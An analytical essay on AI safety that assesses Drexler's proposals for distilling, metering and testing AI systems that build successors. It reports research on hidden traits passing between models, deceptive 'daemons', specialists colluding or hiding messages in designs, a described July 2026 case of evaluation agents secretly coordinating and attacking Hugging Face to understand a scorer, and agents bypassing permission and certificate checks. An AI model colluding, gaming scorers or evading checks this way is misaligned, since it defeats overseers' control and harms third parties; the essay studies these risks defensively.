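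Later work found that more complicated traits than a harmless liking for cats can also pass from teacher to student. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained a student from the same base model on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names and no French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of the prompts with women's names and none of those with men's names. This is the most worrying result for Drexler's method, because a tendency to behave differently when untested is also a change in behaviour triggered by a condition.

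In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues modified a teacher so that it always tried to cheat at a computer chess game. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Skills also transferred. A student trained on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated questions improved its accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%. Transfer was usually partial, though, and some of it needed special training methods. When the teacher had learned to imitate a small random neural network, the student learned part of that skill, but only if it trained on the teacher's probabilities for each word. Students trained on the words alone learned only the answer format.

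It is less clear how far the effect depends on a shared base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between an OLMo model and a Qwen model in either direction. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some with much smaller models, by running many students under each condition and counting those that showed the trait more strongly than every control. For Pythia models, and for pairs made up of a Pythia and an OLMo model, the results were:

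| Relation between teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

A fresh start therefore greatly weakens the effect but may not eliminate it. Some gains were also far above the median. The largest with different starting weights and data order was 61.1 points.

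Researchers also disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, a method that saves computation by training a small add-on to a network instead of all its weights. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained every weight, and it usually weakened when they changed the instructions that came before the question. One student's answers mentioned wolves up to 50.4% of the time with matching instructions, but never more than 20% with different ones. However, Tang and colleagues got a trait to transfer in a small model while training all its weights, so a developer shouldn't count on the training method alone to prevent the problem.

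Filtering might reduce it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues found the effect depends on a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Leaving these out of training removed most of the effect. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), five tokens in each sequence carried about 71% of the signal for giving malicious answers and 67% for liking owls. But finding such tokens requires comparing teachers that have the trait with ones that don't, and nobody can set up that comparison for a trait they don't suspect.

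A careful developer would have the builder design the learner and its training code, then train the learner from random weights on data the builder didn't write. Lee and colleagues' method takes less compute but is riskier here, because it starts from a partly preserved copy of the old network. They tested whether removed skills came back, but didn't test for hidden traits.

### Could the shortest learner have goals of its own?

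Even if the builder is honest and the data is clean, the smallest system that passes the tests might pursue goals of its own.

In *Open question* (2018), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano posed a simpler version of this question. He asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit (a network of simple logic gates) that solves a problem can be a "daemon", meaning a goal-directed reasoner that solves the problem only because doing so happens to serve its goals. A daemon might stop solving the problem when circumstances change.

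Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit can't contain a daemon. A daemon has to work out whether to do well at its task. Replacing the part of the circuit that makes this decision with the answer "yes" would give a smaller circuit that performs equally well and can never decide otherwise. But he saw no practical way to find the smaller circuit. The parts of a daemon could be so tangled, or even encrypted, that no efficient procedure could turn it into something smaller. Drexler's idea of building new structures partly avoids this problem, because the builder can work from the tasks and ignore the old circuit.

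Christiano's argument applies better to circuits than to Drexler's measure, description length. Each step of a calculation takes up gates in a circuit, so unnecessary reasoning makes the circuit bigger. Description length counts only the program, and a short program can run for a very long time. Suppose a system could pass the tests with 20 separate habits of 500 bits each, or 10,000 bits in total. A general planner might take 4,000 bits and a simple goal another 50. If pursuing the goal involves passing the tests, the planner and goal together do the same job in 4,050 bits. The planner may spend hours working out that it should cooperate, but this doesn't make the program longer. In the discussion under *Open question*, Christiano wrote that a preference for simplicity "clearly leads to daemons in the limit".

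The obvious remedy is to penalise computing time as well as length. In 2019, Evan Hubinger, working at OpenAI with guidance from Christiano, argued that even this gives no guarantee:

1. Take a set of tasks of the form "classify this image, given these training examples". Suppose the smallest circuit that solves them works by searching for a good model and then running it.
2. Suppose that on at least one of the tasks, the search finds a deceptive model.
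3. Combine the tasks into one by choosing one of them at random at the start. A circuit's expected score on the combined task is its average score on the separate tasks.
4. The smallest circuit that reaches a given score on the combined task is therefore the same searching circuit as before.
5. That circuit behaves deceptively on at least one input.

The argument works because the smallest procedure for finding models doesn't have to find the smallest models. It assumes that the circuit searches for models and that the search produces a deceptive one at least once. If there were only a few tasks, the smallest circuit might store the answers instead of searching. The same argument would work for any property other than deception, so it doesn't show that deception is likely.

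Drexler can't easily reject the first premise, because his criterial tasks require the product to learn from a curriculum. Even if the learner is small and harmless when the builder produces it, it will create new internal models as people teach it, and the size measure hasn't been applied to those. Drexler's optional second distillation, after the teaching, would help reduce their size but wouldn't guarantee that they have no goals.

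A commenter on Christiano's post called Hubinger's argument a "reasonably convincing negative answer", but thought that penalising computation might still help. If people could find a search method that never produces deceptive models, they might also be able to get the system to use it in its own searches. The commenter thought it was totally unclear whether this would work.

Participants in the same discussion distinguished two kinds of daemon that call for different responses. Wei Dai pointed out that evolution gave people goals that used to promote reproduction, such as eating tasty food and making friends, rather than the goal of reproducing as much as possible. A compact system might contain similar shortcuts and follow them in situations where they no longer help. Christiano thought developers could find many of these by testing a wider range of situations. The second kind, a system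 that passes tests only to survive, is much harder to deal with because it will look for the first chance to defect unnoticed.

A more exotic argument concerns very simple programs. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out Christiano's argument that some short programs would simulate whole worlds containing agents, and that these agents might deliberately distort the predictions to get what they want. Cole Wyeth had doubted the argument but gave it some credence in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), with many reservations. A commenter on the post replied that no robot could run Solomonoff induction, and that the argument might not apply to the approximations a robot would have to use.

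A developer can probably ignore simulated worlds, since a builder with limited resources would have no practical way to use them. The planner example requires only that planning is useful for many tasks and that goals can be described briefly. A short description is therefore evidence that a system lacks detailed knowledge, but very weak evidence that it lacks goals.

The developer can reduce this risk through the choice of tasks. If a test requires the system to predict an opponent who is trying to deceive it, even the smallest solution may contain a model of a deceiver. Tests of theorem proving or circuit design don't require such a model. The developer can also limit the product's computing time, which leaves less of it for elaborate private reasoning.

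### Can learning come apart from knowledge?

The method assumes that the ability to learn doesn't depend on a large store of facts. In 2015, Drexler pointed out that machine learning already kept the two separate. He thought they might later become entangled, but that distillation could separate them again.

In language models, the ability to learn has become entangled with knowledge. The training code is still small, but a network with random weights learns slowly and needs vast amounts of text. A trained model can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, but it acquired that ability along with its facts, so removing the facts might damage the ability.

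Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has argued for a "cognitive core", a model of perhaps a few billion parameters that keeps its general ability but lacks most encyclopaedic knowledge, and looks facts up when needed. This aim is more modest than Drexler's, since Karpathy's model would still contain knowledge of human language and a rough picture of the world.

The experiments above give only indirect evidence. Lee and colleagues showed that a network can keep English without Korean, and addition without multiplication, so one body of knowledge can sometimes be left out without ruining another, but their models still knew a lot about something. The letter-counting result suggests more entanglement, because a narrow skill affected answers to unrelated questions strongly enough for another model to pick it up. Gurnee and colleagues' work on Claude suggests some separation inside a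 model, since suppressing the activity that the J-lens reads stopped multi-step reasoning while simpler skills survived. But the part they suppressed holds learned concepts, and they didn't show that this part would work without those concepts.

Researchers could test directly whether Drexler's plan is practical by removing general knowledge from a model in stages and measuring how quickly each smaller version learns something new. They could invent a language and a set of physical laws that appear in no training data, then teach both to models with different amounts of prior knowledge. If the models learned just as quickly with a tenth or a hundredth of the facts, the plan would look much more practical. If learning speed fell along with the number of facts, the smallest good learner might be quite large and know a lot about the world.

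Drexler notes that infants can grow into professors. That takes decades of teaching and experience, however. A distilled AI might learn far faster, but if educating it cost as much as training a leading model, competition would push developers towards skipping the distillation.

### Does improvement come before strong agency?

Most worries about a hostile builder disappear if Drexler is right that AI will be capable of recursive improvement before its agency is strong enough to be dangerous.

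The record up to late 2026 doesn't fit this order well. Leading models already have the broad knowledge of the world that strong agency requires. They can also carry out long tasks in the world, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. But nobody has publicly shown that an AI system can do most of the work of building a better one. Long-range goals seem to be the missing part of strong agency. Nobody has demonstrated that these models have them, but the models are opaque, so it is hard to tell.

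So the assumption isn't clearly false, but models have developed much of what makes an agent dangerous before the ability to build a superhuman learner. By the time a model has that ability, it will probably also understand its developers, their tests and the reasons they might want to replace it. An analyst shouldn't assume that such a model is harmless just because it is new.

A developer could check whether Drexler's order holds in a particular project by giving every saved version of the system two sets of tests. The first would measure how well the system builds other AI systems, and the second how well it pursues a long plan, reasons about its own evaluation and gets round restrictions. The order would hold if some saved version did well on the first set and badly on the second. A system could deliberately do badly on the second set, so the result would be more convincing if earlier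 and weaker versions also did badly and scores on it rose smoothly.

If no saved state qualifies, Drexler proposes falling back to an early one and redeveloping the capacity for improvement by another route. That early state has to be harmless, and although people can't confirm that an opaque system has no bad aims, they can choose one too weak to act on them. A state from early in training that can't complete a task of a few steps is much safer than an advanced model that passed an audit. The safest is the untrained network, which has random weights and hasn't learned anything.

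Going back that far takes a lot of work because the developer has to build the capability again. Repeating the same training would probably produce the same kind of system, so the new training has to teach programming, mathematics and AI design while withholding much of the world knowledge that usually comes with them, for example by filtering the data. Nobody knows whether this would produce a system that can build better AI. A developer would also want help from its most advanced model, but if that model wrote the new training code or data, its influence would carry over despite the return to an early state. People would have to do that work themselves or use weaker systems, while their competitors kept using the strongest ones.

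## Limiting what systems know and remember, and combining specialists

Distillation would give developers a learner that knows very little. Its development after that depends on what people teach it, what it keeps from its work and what they connect it to. Drexler proposes controlling these through knowledge metering, checkpoint/restart and composition, respectively. Developers can also apply these controls to a system trained in the ordinary way, although it would start with far more knowledge.

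### Choosing what to leave out

A developer meters knowledge by working out what a task requires and teaching the system only that. Drexler's example is an AI system that specializes in hypersonic aircraft. It has to solve structural, mechanical, thermal and aerodynamic problems together, but it doesn't need to know about language, politics or geophysics. He thinks leaving these out may take some care but needn't always be difficult.

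Companies that train language models mostly work the other way round, collecting an enormous amount of text and then removing what they don't want. A filter that catches 99% of a million unwanted documents still lets 10,000 through, and the system may learn something dangerous from them without anyone noticing. By contrast, if a developer forgets to teach a specialist something useful, somebody notices because the specialist does its job badly.

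Even so, filtering can work surprisingly well. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without biology text that served as a harmless stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. A more selective version used a small classifier to review the flagged documents from the final stage and restore some of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

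The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed material when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense. They also resisted retraining on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Retraining on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly undid one of those added safeguards but had no such effect on the filtered models. This is useful if AI is going to build on existing AI, because ordinary further training is less likely to undo filtering than to undo safeguards added later.

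O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens, less than 0.1% of the 550 billion in the original training, is not a lot for a determined attacker. They suspect that good data on a dangerous subject would be harder to get than computing time, since the stand-in dataset and its tests cost over $200,000 to make.

They also added false information about the subject to the training data, hoping to protect the models further, but this often raised the models' scores on the real material. The researchers suspect that text that sounded like biology made the models better at guessing, so leaving the subject out seems safer than adding false information about it.

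Filtering can do more when it removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, since a document about farming might contain one sentence about a disease. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used this method to remove medical knowledge while trying to keep the rest of biology. On medical text, their largest model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology and equally well in other subjects.

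Filtering became more effective as the models grew, but the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if much larger models can learn a subject from the few examples that slip through. As an early example, they cite the language model GPT-2, which picked up basic French from stray phrases in English documents. Even small increases in the classifier's error rate made filtering much less effective, and their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens.

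The labels came from models far more capable than the ones being trained. A developer training a superintelligent learner would have no system more capable than the learner to label the data, and might not recognise everything the learner could use. This is another reason to prefer a short curriculum that people choose item by item.

### Checking that the knowledge is missing

An auditor can examine a system's training data. If they read 3,000 documents chosen at random and find nothing unwanted, they can be 95% confident that less than about 0.1% of the documents are unwanted. In a collection of 300 million documents, that could still leave nearly 300,000 unwanted ones. If the training data contains only 3,000 documents, the auditor can read all of them.

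The other approach is to test the finished system with questions, but a badly designed test can be very misleading. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on their original test, compared with 25% for random guessing among four answers. A model could therefore appear to know the subject because it was good at multiple-choice tests. They removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

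A system can also fail a question about something it did learn. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) deals with this problem in models trained only on historical text. Its test consists of questions about 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Correct answers about events after a model's cutoff date suggest that later text leaked into the training data, but wrong answers are informative only if the model can recall events from before the cutoff. A model that correctly answers 70% of the earlier questions and 2% of the later ones probably lacks the later knowledge, whereas scores of 3% and 2% would show almost nothing.

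An auditor of a specialist could use the same design, mixing questions of similar difficulty about permitted and forbidden subjects. This would catch careless leaks but not a system that deliberately gave wrong answers about the forbidden subjects, so the record of what went into the system is still better evidence.

### What a system can work out for itself

Metering works only as well as people can judge what a system could infer from its curriculum. Drexler thinks this may be extraordinarily hard when the curriculum includes informal knowledge about the world.

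*Connecting the Dots* (2024) shows that a model can learn something that no training document states. The researchers gave five cities, including Paris and Tokyo, meaningless names such as "City 50337". They then trained GPT-3.5 on slightly inaccurate distances and directions between these places and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. Afterwards, without this data in its prompt, the model could often name the country or the city, or say what people eat there. In other tasks, models learned how biased a coin was from the results of individual flips, and could define a function after seeing only its inputs and outputs.

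The ability was unreliable. The models never learned some of the functions, though GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task compared. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) reports that models struggle to combine facts from training into new knowledge, though they do it easily when the facts are in the prompt. More worryingly, *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, after training on descriptions of fictitious chatbots, could identify at least one of them from examples of its answers. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this. If the ability keeps improving, a filter that worked on one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

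Counting bits helps to show what metering can and can't prevent. Picking out one city from 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A system that already has a map of the world can easily get that much from a few rough distances. But no small collection of hints contains the 2,000,000-bit vocabulary from the distillation example. So metering should be much better at keeping a large body of knowledge out of a system than at hiding a single fact from a system that knows all the surrounding facts. Metering also can't hide anything a system can work out by reasoning from what it already knows. For example, a system that knows enough general chemistry might work out how to make a poison that none of its textbooks mention.

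In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discussed a similar measure called "stunting", which limits a system's intellectual abilities or its access to information. He was more pessimistic than Drexler. He thought that a sufficiently superior mind might learn a good deal about the outside world from the design of its own code and hardware. He also thought that a system with too little stunting may still be able to escape control, while too much would reduce it to ordinary software.

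Drexler's proposal weakens the dilemma by limiting what a system knows but not its ability to learn, so a specialist can excel at its own subject. Bostrom's point still applies, because a system might well infer from its code and hardware that skilled engineers built it and that a semiconductor industry exists. But it is hard to see how it could infer the engineers' names, their language or the location of its off switch.

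Models trained on old text give a rough idea of how hard it is to infer facts about history. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text published before 1931. They measured the model's surprise at short descriptions of later events, meaning how low a probability it gave to the words. Surprise rose after the cutoff, particularly for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off, according to a passage of theirs quoted in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the model's answers express doubt that there will be a second world war and describe 2026 as a world of steamships and railways.

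A superintelligence would do better than this. It might see that a second war was likely, or that computers were possible. But many events depended on accidents that left no trace in the earlier record, and intelligence doesn't help predict those.

### Starting again after each task

Limiting the information a specialist gets in training isn't enough if it keeps learning while it works. Each task gives it some information about the outside world, at least about what people want done. With checkpoint/restart, the developer returns the specialist to its trained state before every task, so this information doesn't build up.

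Suppose each task brings in 1 megabyte. In English text, that is roughly 170,000 words, or about two novels. After 10,000 tasks, the two policies give:

- **Keep everything:** 10,000 × 1 MB = 10,000 MB, or up to 10 gigabytes.
- **Restart each time:** at most 1 MB at any moment, however many tasks the system has done.

The second limit doesn't depend on anyone understanding the system or knowing its goals. It also prevents the system from accumulating knowledge about its users over time. Drexler adds that a fixed starting state makes behaviour consistent and errors easier to trace, so engineers have ordinary reasons to want it.

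Language models are well suited to this policy because their weights normally stay the same while people use them. However, many current agents have a memory outside the model. They save notes or earlier conversations as text and read some of it at the start of later tasks. This lets an agent continue a project from last week, remember a customer's preferences and avoid repeating a mistake.

The drawback is that the 1-megabyte limit no longer holds. An agent that saves 10 kilobytes of notes from each of 10,000 tasks accumulates 100 megabytes, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute over 1,000 hours to check. The agent also chooses which notes to save, so they may contain what is most useful to it. Developers can no longer assume that the deployed agent behaves like the one they tested, because it has read a great deal since then.

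Notes are at least easier to control than changes to weights, because people can read them, delete them or limit their size. If notes were limited to 1 megabyte, an agent would have at most 2 megabytes from its tasks available at once. Drexler suggests a stricter compromise, in which a system keeps only finished products in a standard form, such as theorems, digital circuits or mechanical designs. It could then build on earlier results without keeping the conversations that led to them.

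Restarting has two other weaknesses. An agent that spends a month on one project may take in gigabytes of data before it finishes, so the developer has to divide the work into short pieces to stay within the limit. Restarting also doesn't undo what the system did outside its own memory. If it left a message in a shared folder, the next copy can read it, and the restart achieves very little.

### An engineering team made of specialists

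A specialist that starts afresh each time and knows only aerodynamics isn't much use alone. Drexler therefore combines specialists, and works through the example of a system that designs machines for people. Say someone wants a water pump that moves 5 litres a minute, weighs less than 2 kilograms and runs quietly. The request would go through these stages:

1. **The chat-and-sketch bot** discusses the pump with the user in words and drawings. It knows the user's language and preferences and the vocabulary of pumps. It produces annotated diagrams and a table of requirements.
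2. **The specification generator** turns these into a formal, essentially physical description. If "quietly" is ambiguous, or no pump could meet all the requirements, it flags the problem.
3. **The specification explainer** works in the opposite direction, translating physical descriptions into a form that the bot can present to the user.
4. **The design generators** propose pumps that fit the description, sometimes starting from earlier designs.
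5. **The design evaluators** test each proposal against physical limits and the user's requirements, with the help of a separate simulation service. The generators then try again.
6. **The curator** stores designs that are both new and good enough in a catalogue, where later searches can find them.

In practice, each stage would contain many smaller specialists. Drexler would organise them the way an engineering company divides a product into subsystems and gives the optics, structures and electronics to different people.

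This arrangement separates knowledge of people from knowledge of engineering. The bot can talk to the user but has no part in designing the pump. That work is done by the generators, which have never learned a human language and send back only a design. The catalogue lets the system improve with experience even if every specialist restarts after each task.

The catalogue and the designs could still carry hidden information. Suppose a design lists 50 measurements to six decimal places, but only the first three places matter. The last three digits of each measurement can hold about 10 bits, so the design has room for 500 hidden bits, enough for a message of about 60 characters. Rounding every measurement to three places would remove the message. Drexler recommends storing designs in a compact standard form, mainly because this makes them more general and easier to search, but it would also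 leave less room for messages.

### When safe parts make an unsafe whole

Drexler warns that people could combine specialists into systems with "emergent and effectively unconstrained superintelligent capabilities". He also warns that even a system built exactly to his template might carry unacceptable risks, because no sharp line separates engineering design from strategic planning.

Suppose one specialist writes persuasive letters, another finds people's addresses, and a third transfers money. Each has harmless uses, but together they could run a fraud. Auditing each specialist separately would miss this, because the danger comes from connecting them. The auditor has to assess what the whole system can do, and reassess it whenever someone adds a part.

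Limiting what generators know also creates a risk, because a generator with no knowledge of people can't recognise that a design would hurt them. If a user asks for a weapon component, the generators will treat it as an ordinary engineering problem. Only the bot is in a position to refuse, so it needs some knowledge of what people might do with the product.

Experiments suggest that a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows little about. When Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to decline medical questions, the models with the medical tokens removed did so about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. But filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so such a model could probably refuse questions about a whole field, but not only those about its dangerous part.

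O'Brien and colleagues also distinguish knowledge from propensities, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way. Filtering worked for precise scientific facts, but other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models sometimes became easier to provoke into bad behaviour. A tendency to deceive is a propensity and needs few facts, so metering is unlikely to remove it and can only limit what a deceptive system knows.

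That limit lasts only as long as nobody supplies the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models the summary of a scientific paper along with a question about it, and the models did well even though the subject had been filtered out of their training data. A second safeguard made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and access to the text. In a system that combines specialists, one could supply the passage and another could use it.

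### Could the specialists conspire?

The specialists might also cooperate deliberately against the people who use them. In his 2019 report, Drexler argued that developers can easily prevent this. He imagined several superintelligent systems answering questions and others criticising the answers, and assumed that any of them might be untrustworthy.

To deceive people, the systems would have to agree on a lie and stick to it. This is easiest when they are few and alike, interact repeatedly, can all see what the others do, and have a plan that works even if some refuse to join. Developers can create the opposite conditions by using many systems with different training and different information, rewarding critics for exposing errors, and restarting each system so that it can't build a relationship with the others. One honest critic could then be enough to make the plan fail. Drexler points out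 that most of these choices also give better answers, so developers would have reason to make them anyway.

The argument's strength depends on how different the critics are. Suppose each of ten critics has a 50% chance of going along with a lie. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten do so is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If they are copies of one model and see the same information, they may all decide the same way, and the chance could be close to 50%. Drexler raised this problem in 2015, when he asked which safeguards fail independently, so that one can multiply their probabilities of failure, and which fail together.

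He also addressed the worst case, in which superintelligent systems infer one another's existence and coordinate without communicating. He argued that such systems would also infer that some of the others are unlike them and are there to catch liars, so they would see that collusion was risky. This argument is persuasive only if developers have actually included systems that catch liars.

The 2019 argument takes one thing for granted, that developers can control what information reaches each system.

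### What happened in July 2026

That assumption failed badly in an incident at OpenAI, which METR investigated and described in an account published in August 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

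The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

Compared with Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion, the situation looked like this:

| What makes collusion difficult | What happened in July |
|---|---|
| There are many systems, and all of them have to join | There were many agents, but the attack went ahead without about 500 of them |
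| The systems have different or opposing aims | The agents were taking part in the same evaluation, which gave them a common interest in its scorer |
| Each system acts once and can't see what the others do | The agents could exchange messages and files again and again |
| The systems lack shared knowledge of their situation | The board gave them a way to share what they found |

The incident therefore doesn't refute Drexler's argument, because few of his conditions held. But it does refute a careless version of it, in which many agents are safe just because they are separate. Here, having more agents made things worse by giving the attack more participants. An ordinary interest in their scores was apparently enough to make the agents cooperate, without any long-range plan against humanity.

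It also shows that isolation has to be tested. 1,200 agents form 719,400 possible pairs, too many for anyone to check every route between them by hand, and a single place where all the agents can read and write connects every pair. A developer could put a different random phrase in each agent's instructions and then search the other agents' inputs for it. Finding a phrase where it shouldn't be means information is getting through. The agents may still be communicating in other words even if the search finds nothing, so the developer should also keep an inventory of every place where an agent can write.

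Restarting the agents wouldn't have helped either, as long as the messages stayed on the board.

### Why not use one general model?

A developer could avoid many of these complications by using one model with broad knowledge, as leading companies have mostly done. The obvious objection to Drexler's plan is that general models will outcompete specialists.

Drexler has accepted part of the objection. In his 2019 report, he acknowledged that some tasks need broad knowledge. A good translation system, for example, has to understand sport, science and human motives, because people write about all of them. He argued that such a system can still be safe if it has a narrow job, such as turning one piece of text into another. By 2023, he had conceded that language models combine many abilities in a single system more easily than he had expected, and that general agents may therefore be easier to build.

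Drexler's recent restatement, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, relies much less on narrow knowledge. It describes AI as a resource that people can organise, and compares the result to an institution that sends a spacecraft to the Moon without anyone understanding the whole project. Competing models would propose plans, other models would criticise them, and people would choose among them. Further systems would carry out limited tasks with fixed budgets. Drexler thinks this structure can make the whole system trustworthy without a guarantee that every part is reliable. He also notes that leading AI products increasingly combine several components.

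In 2023 a critic replied to him that this misses why people want a single powerful agent. In a military conflict, an agent that has all the information and decides alone can react faster than a team that has to pass proposals to critics and then to a person. Someone who wants to get rich may prefer an agent that will simply go and make money. Another participant answered that, when lives are at stake, engineers wouldn't accept a system that keeps modifying itself, because it might no longer be the system they tested.

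The speed argument seems strong for cyberattacks and financial trading, where seconds matter, and weak for designing pumps or new AI systems, where experiments take much longer than a review. Drexler has argued that people can keep control of major strategic decisions without losing out to competitors, because such decisions are important and rarely urgent. *Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety* is fairly sceptical about this. A company may not need to let AI make its strategic decisions, but a rival that skips the review will still save some time and money.

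If developers put the same general model in every role of Drexler's design, they can still give each copy a limited task, restart it and monitor what passes between the parts. But every copy has all of the model's knowledge, so the copy assigned to engineering can also understand and manipulate its user. The critics also resemble the systems they criticise, so both are more likely to make the same mistake or tell the same lie.

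Developers can recover some of what they lose by using critics from different companies, or at least with different training, and giving each one only the information it needs. For tasks with their own formal language, such as proving theorems or laying out circuits, true specialists may remain competitive because the work requires little knowledge of the world.

For everything else, a general model with deliberate gaps in its knowledge is a more realistic aim than a team of narrow specialists. Filtering is cheap, and customers won't miss most of the information about making a virus more dangerous. A model that helps build its successors could have other gaps. Rathi and Radford suggest removing material about how researchers monitor a model's reasoning or set traps to see whether it will misbehave, though they haven't tested this. The developer would also have to keep that material out of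 the model's tasks, notes and search results, where the model could otherwise read it.

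## Testing a successor that cannot be read

Each time an AI system builds a successor, the developer has to decide whether to use it. Audits of the successor's internals can justify rejecting it but not approving it, and nobody can prove much of interest about an opaque network. The decision therefore depends mostly on evidence from outside the network. The developer can test how the successor behaves, compare it with the previous generation, introduce it in stages, and make sure they can switch back to the previous generation.

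### What each kind of evidence is worth

If a successor completes 3,000 test tasks without a serious failure, that suggests its rate of serious failure is below about 0.1%. At a million tasks a day, this could still mean up to 1,000 serious failures a day. The result also applies only to tasks like those in the test.

Many tests are also weaker than they look. In the survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe TeSearch, which searches for small sets of tests that detect changes in software. For one coding agent, the project's own tests rejected only 25.3% of the revisions that changed its behaviour. TeSearch's tests rejected far more, but still only 59.9%, and they wrongly rejected 4.0% of the revisions that left its behaviour the same.

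Comparing a successor with the previous generation shows whether it is better or worse, if the test is large enough. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) cites a chess programmer's estimate that confirming a 1% improvement in a chess program takes more than 10,000 games. Even 10,000 may be too few, because 5,050 wins in 10,000 games, ignoring draws, is only one standard deviation above an even score. A program no better than its rival would do at least that well about 16% of the time. At the same winning rate, reaching two standard deviations takes 40,000 games. By the same standard, a developer who wants to detect a rise in serious failures from 0.1% to 0.2% needs about 12,000 tasks for each version.

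Turchin and Denkenberger expect the burden of testing to grow, because the number of possible internal states rises exponentially with the number of variables. If they are right, testing could become the slowest part of recursive improvement, and competition would push developers to do less of it.

Comparing each generation only with the one before can also hide a slow decline. Suppose the original system refuses 99% of dangerous requests, and the developer tolerates a drop of half a percentage point in each successor. Twenty successors in a row could pass while the refusal rate falls to 89%. The developer should keep the original system and compare every generation with it too.

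A successor that performs its tasks better may not build the next system any better or more safely. To find out, the developer has to have the old and new systems each build a successor under the same conditions. Researchers rarely do this. Pu and colleagues cite a review that found 26 studies claiming to have improved an improvement procedure. Only four of them compared the old and new versions with identical starting points and matched budgets.

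In staged use, the developer gives the successor real work while limiting the harm it can do. The first stage might be shadow execution, in which the successor receives copies of real tasks but nobody acts on its answers. The developer could then give it 1% of the work and few permissions, and later more of both. Success at one stage is good evidence about that stage's tasks and permissions but weak evidence about later stages, when the successor may have new opportunities to do harm, such as stealing money once it can make transfers.

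Rollback needs testing as well. A successful drill shows that people can restore an old version, but not that they will notice in time that they need to. OpenAI, for example, took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to trace it to its own agents. Pu and colleagues recommend checking that a rollback also covers memory, tools, permissions and queued actions, and separately recording any effects that remain in the outside world. The restored version must also be free of the fault. If a fault entered in generation 5 and people find it in generation 12, going back to generation 11 will not remove it.

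### How a fault becomes permanent

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how a fault can pass to later generations with the example of two coding agents that both find a way around a permission check. The first produces an unsafe answer but saves nothing from it. The second saves the trick as a reusable skill, earns a high score with it and uses it again. A model trained on the second agent's work may then learn the same trick. A fault becomes a problem for later generations when it survives selection and enters something they inherit.

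Selecting among updates can make faults more common. In an example from Gong and colleagues, a system proposes two updates, one that leads to harmful actions in 10% of cases and one that does so in 30%. The average is 20%, but always selecting the second, perhaps because it scores better on the main task, raises the rate to 30%.

The effect can be much larger when there are many candidates. Suppose 1% of candidates cheat in a way the tests miss, and cheating always earns the top score. If the builder produces 50 candidates and keeps the best, the chance that it keeps one that cheats is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. So the developer needs to know how many candidates the builder tried, and should save the rejected ones to check what the selection favoured.

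There is experimental evidence that strong selection can backfire. Pu and colleagues describe work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who used a reward model (a model that scores answers) to choose among up to 32 answers to each question in a science test. As selection became stronger, accuracy rose to a peak and then declined.

The best experiment on inheritance in either survey is by Roesner and Kohno (2026). They tested Hyperagents, a system that can edit its own improvement procedure, on benchmark tasks involving websites with self-signed security certificates, which browsers normally reject. The system added a permanent instruction to skip the certificate check. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks they hadn't seen before.

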